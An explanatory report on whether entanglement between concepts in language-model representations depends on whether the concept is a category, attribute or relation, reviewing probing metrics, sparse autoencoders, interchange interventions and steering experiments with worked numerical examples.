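# Whether entanglement in neural network representations depends on the type of concept encoded

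## What it means for concepts to be entangled, and what kinds of concept there are

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Those numbers encode information about the input, such as that a word is a verb, that a sentence is about the past, or that Paris is in France. Because the same numbers encode all of this at once, a researcher who reads or changes the part that encodes one concept may also pick up or disturb another. This is called entanglement, and it limits how far anyone can inspect or edit one concept in isolation. Some concepts may be more prone to it than others, and a natural guess is that this depends on whether the concept is a category such as "mammal", an attribute such as a person's birth year, or a relation such as "is the CEO of".

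### From an input to a representation

Most of the evidence comes from language models that use the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Every layer then reads the current vectors, computes an update and adds it on. The update has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately and often supplies stored facts. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result after layer ℓ as

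hₗ = h₀ + Σₖ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h₀ is the starting vector. Nothing gets overwritten wholesale; each layer adds to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream.

The vector at the word "Paris" starts out encoding little more than the identity of the word, and later layers add facts about the city. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Miles Davis. About halfway through the network, the vector at his name already holds what the model needs to answer that he played the trumpet, along with other facts such as his birthplace. A representation is this vector at one layer and one position. In Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model from 2023 used in much of this research, it is 4,096 numbers long.

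### What counts as a feature

In this report, a concept is a variable, such as tense or country, that people define and whose value they can state for each input. Barez and colleagues also include units of information that people have no name for. This report leaves those out because nobody can sort a nameless concept into a kind.

A feature is the part of a representation that researchers take to encode a concept. The simplest candidate is a neuron, a single number in the vector. A direction combines many of these numbers into one weighted sum. A subspace is several directions taken together, so it can encode a concept with many values. Past and present can be two ends of one line, but it is hard to see how nearly two hundred countries could fit on one. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) proposes subspaces as the basic units,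 each grouping many features that share a higher-level concept.

Researchers don't agree on which of these to call a "feature". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and components of circuits among the things the word can refer to, and attributes the confusion to a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with its own neuron. They wrote with the last definition in mind and acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

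Barez and colleagues add a causal condition. A feature's activity must predict the concept, and changing that activity must change the model's behaviour on the concept. Even a feature that meets both requirements may not be the only one that encodes the concept. For example, a direction that makes a model refuse requests, or stop refusing them, may be one of several structures that encode refusal. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) similarly argues that the features extracted by automatic methods are not a unique decomposition of the network's activity. A finding that two concepts overlap therefore applies to two features that a particular method picked out at a particular layer, and another method might have found a pair that overlaps less.

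### Why one neuron responds to several concepts

A single neuron can encode several concepts. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the well-known example of a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, with no known property uniting all three. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they are common in language models too. A forum post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, cites work from 2020 in which neurons in a small language model each responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

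One harmless explanation for a neuron that responds to several concepts is that the concepts' directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes. If a network has two neurons, one encoding tense and the other sentiment, rotating the representation by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both concepts. The two directions are still perpendicular, and no information is lost, since rotating back restores the original. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show that such polysemantic neurons can result from the choice of axes alone. In the residual stream, nothing in the architecture favours the neuron axes, so there is no strong reason to expect concepts to line up with them. A neuron that responds to two concepts is therefore weak evidence that the network has mixed them up.

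The other explanation is superposition, which means storing more features than the representation has dimensions. A plane has only two perpendicular directions, so a third must overlap with at least one of them, and reading one feature then also picks up some of another. Elhage and colleagues tested this in small networks with artificial data. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually active. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five with some overlap, because features that are rarely active together rarely interfere. It is less certain that large language models do the same. Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis and cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

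### Categories, attributes and relations

Three statements about Paris illustrate three kinds of concept. "Paris is a city" puts Paris in a category, a class that each thing either belongs to or doesn't. "The country of Paris is France" gives the value of an attribute, a property that has some value for every entity of the right sort. For Tokyo, the value is Japan. "Paris is the capital of France" states a relation, a link that holds between some pairs of things but not others. It holds for Tokyo and Japan but not for Lyon and France.

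Categories, attributes and relations overlap. That Paris is in Europe can be membership of a category (European cities), the value of an attribute (continent: Europe) or a relation (Paris is located in Europe). A language model may well have learned this fact from the same sentences however a researcher classifies it. More generally, any category is an attribute with the values yes and no, and any attribute is a relation between a thing and its value. But some relations are not attributes. For example, "shares a border with" links France to several countries, so it doesn't give a single value.

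In the main datasets, the label a concept gets depends heavily on who compiled them. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 23 attributes across five types of entity, and for physical objects one of the "attributes" is biological category, alongside colour, size and texture. Hernandez and colleagues start from triplets such as (Rome, is-capital-of, Italy) and label everything a relation. Their 47 relations include what others would call a category ("object superclass"), an attribute ("fruit outside color") and a number ("president birth year"), as well as clear links between two entities, such as "company CEO". Comparing results "for attributes" from one dataset with results "for relations" from the other could easily mean comparing the same sort of concept with itself.

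A rough distinction between relations and attributes still holds. A clear relation links an entity to something that has properties of its own, as when a company is linked to its CEO, who has a birth year and a nationality. A clear attribute, such as the color of an apple, takes its value from a short list shared by many entities. The country of a city fits both descriptions, so it is a borderline case.

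Concepts of all three kinds can also be divided by the sort of knowledge involved. Hernandez and colleagues group their relations into 26 factual, 8 commonsense and 6 linguistic ones, plus 7 that capture social biases, such as the gender a model associates with an occupation. Huang and colleagues also mix factual, linguistic and commonsense attributes. Concepts can also be divided by how many values they have and whether those values are ordered. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, chose their four concepts partly to vary this. Voice (active or passive) and tense (past or present) have two values each, sentiment has three, ordered from negative to positive, and the domain of a text (news, science, fantasy or other) has four with no order. Numerical attributes such as latitude or birth year have many values on a scale.

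These divisions can separate concepts that sound alike. The tense of a sentence is an attribute with two values, while the past tense of a verb, which Hernandez and colleagues include as a relation, has a different value for almost every verb. Both are grammatical concepts, but a network is unlikely to handle them in the same way.

### What entanglement is, and three things it is not

Two concepts are entangled when a representation fails to keep them apart. This shows up in two ways. Read-out overlap occurs when the feature for one concept also carries information about the other, which researchers can measure without changing the model. A side effect occurs when changing the feature for one concept also changes the model's behaviour on the other.

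Huang and colleagues illustrate the side effect with two cities. A model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the researcher replaces the value of its continent feature with the value from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia". If the researcher makes the same replacement in a sentence about the language people speak in Paris, the model should still answer "French". An answer of "Japanese" would mean that the feature carried language as well as continent. One sign of entanglement can appear without the other. Mueller and colleagues found that features that looked cleanly separate on read-out often shifted several concepts when the researchers intervened on them.

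Correlation in the world can be mistaken for entanglement. A city's country determines its continent, so if an intervention changes Paris's country to Japan and the model then places Paris in Asia, the model is arguably correct. Entanglement is a property of the representation, and to establish it a researcher needs cases where the two concepts do not occur together. Mueller and colleagues generated such cases from an artificial grammar, which let them set how often two concepts, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, appeared in the same sentence. They note that if two concepts always vary together, no method can separate them without extra assumptions, though even a couple of exceptions make it possible in theory.

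A concept can also be spread over many features without mixing with any other. Mueller and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to rewrite a representation using a few active units out of many. Most units tracked a single concept, but it generally took about ten of them to predict a concept as well as the units allowed. If ten units all track tense and none responds to sentiment, tense is hard to change through any one of them, but it is not entangled with sentiment.

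Missing knowledge can also look like a side effect, because a model that lacks a fact guesses, and almost any disturbance may change its guess. Huang and colleagues therefore work mainly with facts that the model gets right, and Hernandez and colleagues evaluate only on such facts. This is sensible, but it excludes a much larger share of facts for some concepts than for others. GPT-J, an open language model from 2021, gave the right continent for about 798 of 947 landmarks in the relations dataset, the right CEO for about 90 of 298 companies, and the right mother for about 183 of 994 people. The companies and people that remain are probably the famous ones, so a comparison between kinds of concept may partly compare ordinary facts with very well-known ones.

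### Three questions under one name

Whether entanglement depends on the type of concept can mean three different things, and the evidence for them is of very different quality.

The easiest question to test is whether pairs of concepts within one family differ in how entangled they are, and they seem to. In the city data of Huang and colleagues, language and continent can be separated, but no supervised method they tried could separate latitude and longitude. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports similar graded differences among emotions and among story themes. Steering a model towards one concept shifted others by differing amounts, and the size of the shift correlated with the distance between the two concepts' representations (r = 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for themes).

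It is harder to find out whether whole families of concepts differ in entanglement, for instance whether attributes are more entangled than categories. A fair test needs to use the same model, layer and method for both families, and few studies do this. Otherwise, a gap between two published numbers could come from any difference between the two experiments.

A clear difference in entanglement between families of concepts would not by itself show that the kind of concept causes it. Families also differ in how many values their concepts take, how strongly those concepts correlate in the training text, and how many of the facts a model gets right. For example, if a city's country and language are hard to separate only because most countries have one main language, then two categories that coincide just as often should be equally hard to separate, and calling country and language "attributes"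 would not explain the difficulty. To attribute the difference to the kind of concept, an experiment would have to show that it remains when the number of values, the correlation and the model's accuracy are held fixed.

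## How probes and geometry measure overlap between concepts

Several scores measure read-out overlap, and they can give conflicting results for the same representation. Some compare the directions that encode two concepts. Others count how many concepts each feature, such as a neuron or sparse autoencoder unit, predicts. All of these scores are computed without changing the model, so none can show that the model uses the encoded information.

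### The angle between two directions

To find a direction for a concept, a researcher collects representations of inputs with and without it, and fits a vector that points from the inputs without the concept towards those with it. The cosine between two such directions u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Take u = (1, 0) for tense and v = (0.6, 0.8) for sentiment. Both have length 1, so the cosine is 0.6. Moving the representation by 2 along u raises the read-out along v by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the sentiment reading shifts although only tense was meant to change. At a cosine of 0 it would not shift at all.

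Unrelated directions rarely have a cosine of exactly 0. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama2-7B, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016 (one divided by the square root of 4,096). A cosine of 0.2 would therefore be unusually large in Llama2-7B, though not in a toy network with two dimensions.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, turn the cosine into an orthogonality score for one concept among n:

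Oᵢ = 1 − (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ |cos(cᵢ, cⱼ)|, summed over the other concepts j.

A score of 1 means the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 0 means they all lie along the same line. If tense and sentiment from the example are the only concepts, tense scores 0.4. Adding eight concepts perpendicular to tense raises its score to about 0.93, although its overlap with sentiment hasn't changed. A family's average score therefore depends on which concepts the researcher included.

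The score is also misleading when the list contains several values of one variable. If a variable has two values, such as "past" and "present", their directions are opposite, so their cosine is −1 and the score is 0, the worst possible. The variable then looks completely entangled. If it has ten equally common values arranged symmetrically, the cosine between each pair is only −1/9, and the variable looks nearly clean. Neither result reflects overlap between different concepts.

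The measured overlap between concepts also depends on how their directions are fitted. Erogullari and colleagues refitted the concept directions in trained image classifiers with a penalty for not being perpendicular, leaving the classifiers themselves unchanged. Within 300 rounds of fitting, the directions became perpendicular or nearly so, and they still separated images with and without a concept almost as well as before. The same representation thus contained both overlapping and non-overlapping directions for the same concepts. A high cosine may therefore come from the fitting procedure, particularly when the concepts often occur together in the training images, though this result doesn't establish that the network uses the perpendicular directions.

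Even real overlap can be harmless if the concepts never occur together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) works through a case in which features share a plane and only one is ever active. If five features are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.31. Suppose each vector has a squared length of 1.447. When one feature is active, the read-out is 1.447 along its own direction, 0.447 along each neighbour's, and negative along the other two. Subtracting 0.447 from every read-out and setting negative results to zero leaves exactly 1 for the active feature and 0 for the rest. If two neighbours were active at once, each would come out at 1.447 instead of 1.

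This gives a reason to expect entanglement to depend on the kind of concept. Concepts can share space with little interference if they exclude each other, as the countries a city could be in do, but not if they often occur together. Gurnee and colleagues also argue that interference is a bigger problem for continuous features than for binary ones, because a small value of a continuous feature looks like interference from another feature. Earlier toy experiments fit this: networks packed many more binary features than continuous ones into two dimensions. But, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, the binary features in those experiments also excluded each other, so either property could explain the result.

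### Matching features to concepts

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) starts from a list of features and asks how well single features track the concepts. Mueller and colleagues compute it as

MCC = (1/n) Σⱼ ρ(f̂ⱼ, zⱼ), summed over the n concepts,

where f̂ⱼ is the feature that correlates most strongly with concept zⱼ, and ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient. They split a concept with several values into yes-or-no variables and average over these first.

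Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, instead define the MCC with one-to-one matching, so that no feature can be matched to two concepts. Suppose that one feature correlates 0.9 with tense and 0.8 with voice, and another correlates 0.2 with tense and 0.5 with voice. Under Mueller and colleagues' definition, the first feature is matched to both concepts, and the MCC is the mean of 0.9 and 0.8, which is 0.85. Under one-to-one matching, the best MCC is the mean of 0.9 and 0.5, which is 0.7. Only one-to-one matching penalises the shared feature, and the MCC reported in a paper could follow either definition.

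Joshi and colleagues tested the common scores on artificial representations whose true contents they knew. When the underlying concepts correlated strongly, the MCC of a thoroughly mixed representation reached 0.97. The MCC also rises by chance when there are many features to choose from. For m pure-noise features and n examples, it grows roughly as √(2 ln m / n), which is about 0.44 for 16,384 features and 100 examples. Mueller and colleagues avoid most of this inflation by choosing the features on one set of sentences and scoring them on another in which the concepts are independent.

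### Disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness

*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) uses several scores because a representation can fall short in several ways. A researcher first trains a probe to predict each concept from all the features, then records Rᵢⱼ, the importance of feature i for predicting concept j. The importances for each concept add up to 1.

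Disentanglement measures whether a feature serves one concept or several. Divide the importances of feature i by their sum to get shares Pᵢⱼ. With K concepts,

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ.

A feature with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 for two concepts scores 1 − 0.137 − 0.332, or about 0.53. A feature that serves only one concept scores 1, and one split evenly across all the concepts scores 0. The overall score is the average across features, weighted by each feature's total importance. Because the base of the logarithm is K, the number of concepts, the same shares give a higher score when there are more concepts. Adding eight concepts that the first feature doesn't serve raises its score from 0.53 to 0.86.

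Completeness runs the same calculation for a concept across the L features:

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ.

A concept can be spread over many features, which gives it low completeness, without being entangled with other concepts. Suppose that two of four features track only tense and the other two track only sentiment, all equally well. Each feature then has a disentanglement of 1, but each concept has a completeness of only 0.5. The sparse autoencoders of Mueller and colleagues scored similarly, with high disentanglement but low completeness.

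A low disentanglement score isn't conclusive evidence of overlap either. The 45-degree rotation of tense and sentiment described earlier lowers the score from 1 to 0, while the cosine between the two concepts' directions stays at 0. Eastwood and colleagues similarly note that when a representation mixes concepts linearly, a simple probe can recover every concept perfectly even if disentanglement is the worst possible. The score therefore describes the chosen features rather than the representation as a whole.

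Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's prediction error or, in Mueller and colleagues' version, the probe's accuracy. Measuring it helps detect representations that score well on disentanglement but encode few of the concepts. Joshi and colleagues found that disentanglement stayed perfect when a representation had lost nine of its ten concepts, because the one remaining feature still encoded only one concept.

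Explicitness measures how simple a probe can be and still do well. The researcher trains probes of increasing capacity, such as decision trees of increasing depth, and plots the error against capacity. Then

E = 1 − A / (½ × capacity range × (baseline error − best possible error)),

where A is the area between the curve and the lowest error reached. Suppose that capacity runs from 1 to 3, the baseline error is 1 and the best possible error is 0. Errors of 1, 0.5 and 0 give an area of 1 and an explicitness of 0. Errors of 0.2, 0 and 0 give an area of 0.1 and an explicitness of 0.9, because even the simplest probe came close.

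None of these scores works well when some concepts determine others. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit. Temperature fixes resistance, and resistance and current together fix voltage, so the four quantities have only two degrees of freedom. A representation that keeps only temperature and current has lost nothing, but no existing score can distinguish it from one that has dropped independent information. Facts about entities have the same structure (a city's country fixes its continent), whereas tense and voice can vary independently. Geographical attributes could score worse than grammatical ones for this reason alone.

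### How many neurons each family needs

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that detects a concept using at most k neurons. Setting k = 1 tests whether a single neuron tracks the concept, and raising k shows how many neurons are needed to detect it accurately. Trying every set of k neurons is usually impractical, so researchers rank the neurons first, for instance by how much their average activity differs between inputs with and without the concept.

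In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues ran such probes on over 100 concepts in seven Pythia language models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. They probed neurons inside the MLP layers, where the architecture gives individual neurons a special status. Probes using one well-chosen neuron from the best layer had an average F1 score of about 0.83 across models and concepts, and probes using eight averaged about 0.89. F1 combines the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Even probes using eight random neurons reached 0.755.

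Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons were more specialized for some families of concepts than for others. Some single neurons, mostly in middle layers, responded to a particular human or programming language and little else. Switching off a French neuron in the smallest model raised the prediction error on French text by 8% and barely affected other languages, while switching off one in the largest model raised the error on French by only 0.2%. For compound words such as "social security", many neurons in early layers responded to the phrase but also to many unrelated ones. The summed activations of three such neurons separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers checked.

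As models grew, probes needed fewer neurons to detect facts about people, such as gender or occupation, while the number needed for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Whether a statement was true was hardest to detect. Single neurons did poorly, and the probe needed about 1,024 of them to reach 90% accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that even then the probe was detecting the model's response to an unexpected word rather than falsehood.

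These families don't match the division into categories, attributes and relations. Occupation and part of speech are categories, gender is an attribute, and the only relations are grammatical ones such as subject and object, with none like "is the CEO of". Gurnee and colleagues also turned every concept into yes-or-no questions, and they were not confident that their findings would apply to quantities on a scale.

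The number of neurons is also an ambiguous measure of entanglement. "Athlete" might need several neurons because each one mixes athletes with unrelated things, or because each sport has its own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for different kinds of athlete, but most of these responded to anything about the sport, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to represent Canada. "Living female soccer player" could need three neurons just because it combines three concepts, each with its own dedicated neuron.

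Mueller and colleagues' figure of about ten sparse autoencoder units per concept comes from later k-sparse probes on those units, and it depended on the autoencoder. With the simplest design, the ReLU autoencoder, probes for the same concepts were still improving at 50 units. The selection method also mattered. Choosing units by regression weights worked better for small k, but ranking them by average difference generally overtook it somewhere between five and ten units. A count of ten for one family of concepts and 50 for another means little unless both come from the same units and selection method.

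### Why scores from different families are hard to compare

The score that a probe can get without any information varies between families. A probe that always answers "yes" finds every true case, and if a share p of the examples are true, its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). The share of true examples in Gurnee and colleagues' datasets ranged from 0.11 to 0.50:

| Concepts | Share of true examples | F1 of always "yes" | Accuracy of always "no" |
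|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, being alive, political party | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Part of speech, compound words, type of athlete | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Occupation | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Natural language, programming language | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.89 |

An F1 of 0.67 is worthless for gender but respectable for language, so ranking the concept families by F1 undervalues the language probes. Ranking them by accuracy overvalues those probes, since one that never answers "French" is right 89% of the time.

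The number of values has a similar effect when a probe chooses among all of them. Guessing gets 50% with two equally common values and 25% with four. One remedy is to rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. On that scale, 80% accuracy with two values and 70% with four both score 0.6. This corrects for chance but not for difficulty, because a probe for nearly two hundred countries also has fewer examples of each to learn from.

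The choice of negative examples matters at least as much. If a researcher compares politicians' names with random words, a neuron for people in general will look like a politician neuron. So will a neuron for anything political if the researcher compares them with other people's names. Gurnee and colleagues drew the negative examples for verb tense only from verbs, but those for part of speech from all words, so the two tests were not equally strict. Scores for rare concepts are especially easy to inflate. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles made up less than half of the text that activated it. The rest was section headings, which were too rare among the random negatives to lower the score.

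A linear probe can score well on facts about entities by memorising each entity's label, a problem that tense does not raise. A probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers can fit any yes-or-no labelling of up to 4,097 examples, barring coincidences in how they are arranged, so it could fit arbitrary labels for all 298 companies in the relations dataset of Hernandez and colleagues. If a company appears in both the training and the test sentences, the probe may only be recognising the company. Testing a fact about companies therefore requires companies absent from the training data, whereas new sentences with new verbs are a fair test for tense. Gurnee and colleagues limited the problem by using each name at most three times and reading only the surname, but they do not describe a rule that prevented a person's examples from being split between the training and test sets. High scores for an entity attribute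 and for tense may therefore be evidence of different things.

A probe can also learn a correlation that the model itself does not rely on. Suppose a probe is trained to predict the language spoken in a city, and the country's main language is the correct label for 90% of the cities in the training set. The probe could be right 90% of the time by using country alone, and its direction would then overlap heavily with the one for country even if the model represented the two separately. Testing the probe on the other 10% of cities would expose this. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their language data, which came from parliamentary proceedings, so their probes could have been using topic or style.

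They also switched off the neurons that best predicted gender, occupation and whether a person was alive, while the model answered questions about those facts. The answers changed very little. Perhaps other neurons carried the same information, or perhaps the model had already worked out the fact and these neurons merely responded to it.

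## How interventions measure side effects between concepts

Switching off a neuron removes information that the model may also hold elsewhere, so a small effect is hard to interpret. Researchers learn more by changing a feature's value and checking which of the model's answers change. They can copy the value from another input (an interchange intervention) or push the representation along the feature's direction (steering). Both methods reveal side effects, but their scores are on different scales, and some depend on how many other concepts the researcher tested.

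### Copying Tokyo's continent into Paris

To test whether a continent feature in Llama2-7B also carries language, as in the earlier example, Huang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on a sentence about Tokyo, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and record the representation at the last token of "Tokyo" in a chosen layer.
2. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and pause at the same layer, at the last token of "Paris".
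3. Replace the part of the Paris representation that lies in the continent feature with the matching part of the Tokyo representation, and leave the rest alone.
4. Let the remaining layers run and read the next word, which should now be "Asia".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with "People in Paris speak". The next word should still be "French".

If the feature is a subspace, step 3 is a short calculation. Let the rows of a matrix W be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. The new representation is

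h′ = h_Paris + WᵀW (h_Tokyo − h_Paris).

For example, suppose h_Paris = (1, 3), h_Tokyo = (5, 2) and a feature has the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The difference h_Tokyo − h_Paris is (4, −1), and its component along the feature is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. Adding 1.6 times the direction to h_Paris gives (1.96, 4.28). This new vector has the same component along the feature as h_Tokyo, 4.6, and the same component at right angles to the feature as h_Paris.

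Tokyo's value is a better choice than an arbitrary number because the model computes it for some input. But the mixture of Paris and Tokyo may still be unlike anything the model normally computes, so a strange answer isn't always a sign of entanglement.

### Cause, Iso and the meaning of 50%

Huang and colleagues score a feature for attribute A with two percentages:

- Cause is how often the answer about A changes to the other entity's value.
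- Iso is how often the answer about another attribute stays the same, averaged over all the other attributes.

The overall score, called Disentangle, is the average of Cause and Iso. If swapping a continent feature changes the continent in 80% of cases, keeps the language in 90% and keeps the timezone in 50%, then Cause is 80%, Iso is 70% and the overall score is 75%.

A score of 50% means no separation. If the researcher swaps the whole representation, the model should treat Paris as Tokyo in every respect, which gives a Cause of 100% and an Iso of 0%. If the researcher swaps nothing, Cause is 0% and Iso is 100%. Cause and Iso average 50% in both cases, so a feature that scores 60% is only a fifth of the way from no separation to perfect separation.

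Whole swaps scored only about 40% in Huang and colleagues' tests. A score below 50% implies that some answers, here about one in five, matched neither entity. Swapping one token's representation in one layer is evidently not always enough to turn one entity into another, perhaps because other tokens of the name still carry information.

The 50% figure also assumes that the two entities differ in every attribute. Suppose a quarter of the pairs of cities share a continent. An intervention that swaps nothing then gives the "right" new continent 25% of the time and scores 62.5%. Attributes with few possible values coincide more often, so their baseline is higher unless the researcher leaves out pairs that share a value. A two-valued attribute could therefore appear better separated than country only because its baseline is higher.

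### Learning which subspace to swap

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which finds a subspace by training on the swaps themselves. DAS starts with a random rotation of the representation, so no coordinate has any particular meaning. It then swaps the first k coordinates between two inputs and adjusts the rotation to make the desired answer ("Asia") more likely, while the model's weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) states the underlying hypothesis that some reversible transformation splits the representation into perpendicular subspaces, one for each concept, plus a remainder that has no effect on behaviour.

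The researcher has to choose k. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 of Llama2-7B's 4,096 dimensions, and larger features generally had a higher Cause but a lower Iso. A later version of the method, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns k along with the rotation. A concept with 158 values, such as country in Huang and colleagues' data, may well need more dimensions than one with two, so it could show more side effects.

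A successful swap doesn't establish that the subspace encodes only the intended concept. In small tests, *Finding Alignments* found perfect matches for two relations, equality between two things and entailment between two words. The entailment subspace broke down into smaller parts that encoded the identity of the words, but the equality subspace did not.

DAS also has a more basic limitation for measuring entanglement, which is that it trains only on Cause. A subspace that carries country as well as continent passes the continent test just as easily as one that carries continent alone. Huang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changing other attributes. Their multi-task version, MDAS, minimises

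L = L_Cause(A) + (1/n) Σ L_Iso(B), summed over the n other attributes B,

where L_Cause is the error on questions whose answer should change and L_Iso(B) is the error on questions about B, whose answer should not. MDAS had the best average score of the seven methods they compared.

If MDAS can't separate two attributes, that is better evidence of entanglement than the same failure by DAS, because MDAS is trained to find a subspace that changes one attribute without changing the others. It is not proof, since MDAS only searches for linear subspaces at one token and layer, and training may not find the best one. When MDAS does succeed, the result covers only the attributes tested, and the same swap could still disturb others.

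*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) shows how much the choice of feature matters. It tests whether GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, represents a city's country separately from its continent, using 40 cities whose country and continent the model gets right. DAS scored about 95% in the first seven layers, so the two attributes have separate linear subspaces there. Sets of neurons scored only about 70%, and none of the four sparse autoencoders did clearly better.

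Even 70% may overstate how well the neurons separate country from continent. In layer 1, the set chosen for country contained 89% of all neurons, and the set for continent contained 12%. Swapping the country set changed the country 96% of the time but preserved the continent only 46% of the time. Swapping every neuron would give about the same result if nearly half of the city pairs shared a continent. Chaudhary and Geiger guard against such overstatement by plotting the score for swapping no neurons beside the other scores.

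Passing the representation through one of the autoencoders without swapping anything reduced the model's accuracy on the layer-1 questions to about 50%. So a low score for that autoencoder is partly due to lost knowledge rather than entanglement.

### Selectivity and independence under steering

In steering, the researcher turns a feature up, instead of copying its value from another input, and measures how much each concept changes. Mueller and colleagues measure this change in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that a probe on the final layer assigns to a concept value such as "past tense". An increase in p from 50% to 88% raises the log-odds by about 2.

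Let Sᵢⱼ be the change in the log-odds of value j when the researcher steers the feature for value i. Then

selectivity of feature i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ|

independence of concept value i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|

where both sums leave out i and the other values of the same concept. Selectivity measures how much a feature disturbs other concepts. Independence measures how much a concept moves when other features change. A tense feature could affect nothing but tense, and so be selective, while the features for sentiment and domain also shift tense, so that tense is not independent.

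Selectivity falls as the researcher counts more off-target values. Suppose that steering a past-tense feature raises the log-odds of past tense by 2 and shifts every off-target value by 0.5. With four off-target values, the side effects sum to 2 and selectivity is 1.0. With eight, they sum to 4 and selectivity is 0.5, although the feature has not changed.

Dividing the target effect by the sum of side effects puts concepts with few values at a disadvantage. Mueller and colleagues' four concepts have eleven values in total. If the sum covers all of these, a feature for voice, which has two values, has nine off-target values, while a feature for domain, which has four, has seven. With a target effect of 2 and a side effect of 0.25 on each off-target value, voice would score 0.89 and domain 1.14. Dividing by the average side effect would remove this difference. Iso already uses an average, although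 it still depends on which attributes the researcher includes.

The two approaches also differ in how large a side effect must be to count. If the probability of an answer drops from 99% to 97%, its log-odds fall by about 1, but the model will nearly always give the same answer. This shift affects selectivity but not Iso, so a feature could have an almost perfect Iso and poor selectivity. Scores from the two measures should not go into one ranking.

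### Features that look separate but don't steer separately

Mueller and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test of whether read-out predicts side effects. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, domain and sentiment. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labelled active, present, science and positive, while "The event was explained in the recent report" is labelled passive, past, news and neutral. They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and the much larger Gemma-2-2B, and trained probes and several designs of sparse autoencoder on the resulting representations.

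One experiment varied the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain from 0 to 1, but only in the data for the probes and autoencoders. The language models were already trained and stayed fixed, so the experiment can't show whether correlations in a model's own training text cause entanglement.

The concepts looked well separated on read-out. Probes on the middle layer were nearly perfect on their own concept and at chance on the others. The probes' correlation with the concepts held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 between the two concepts and dropped sharply from about 0.9. Because most autoencoder units also tracked a single concept, Mueller and colleagues expected steering a unit to affect mainly its own concept, and expected failures to come from too weak an effect on that concept.

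For each concept value, they took the unit that correlated with it most strongly, set that unit to five times its highest activation in the training data, and measured the change in every concept. Steering raised the target but also changed many unrelated concepts. The table gives mean scores at correlations of 0.1 and 0.9, with the best score for any single feature or concept in brackets.

| Autoencoder | Correlation | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B | Independence, Pythia-70M | Independence, Gemma-2-2B |
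|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.24 (0.49) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.43 (0.65) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.76 (1.25) |
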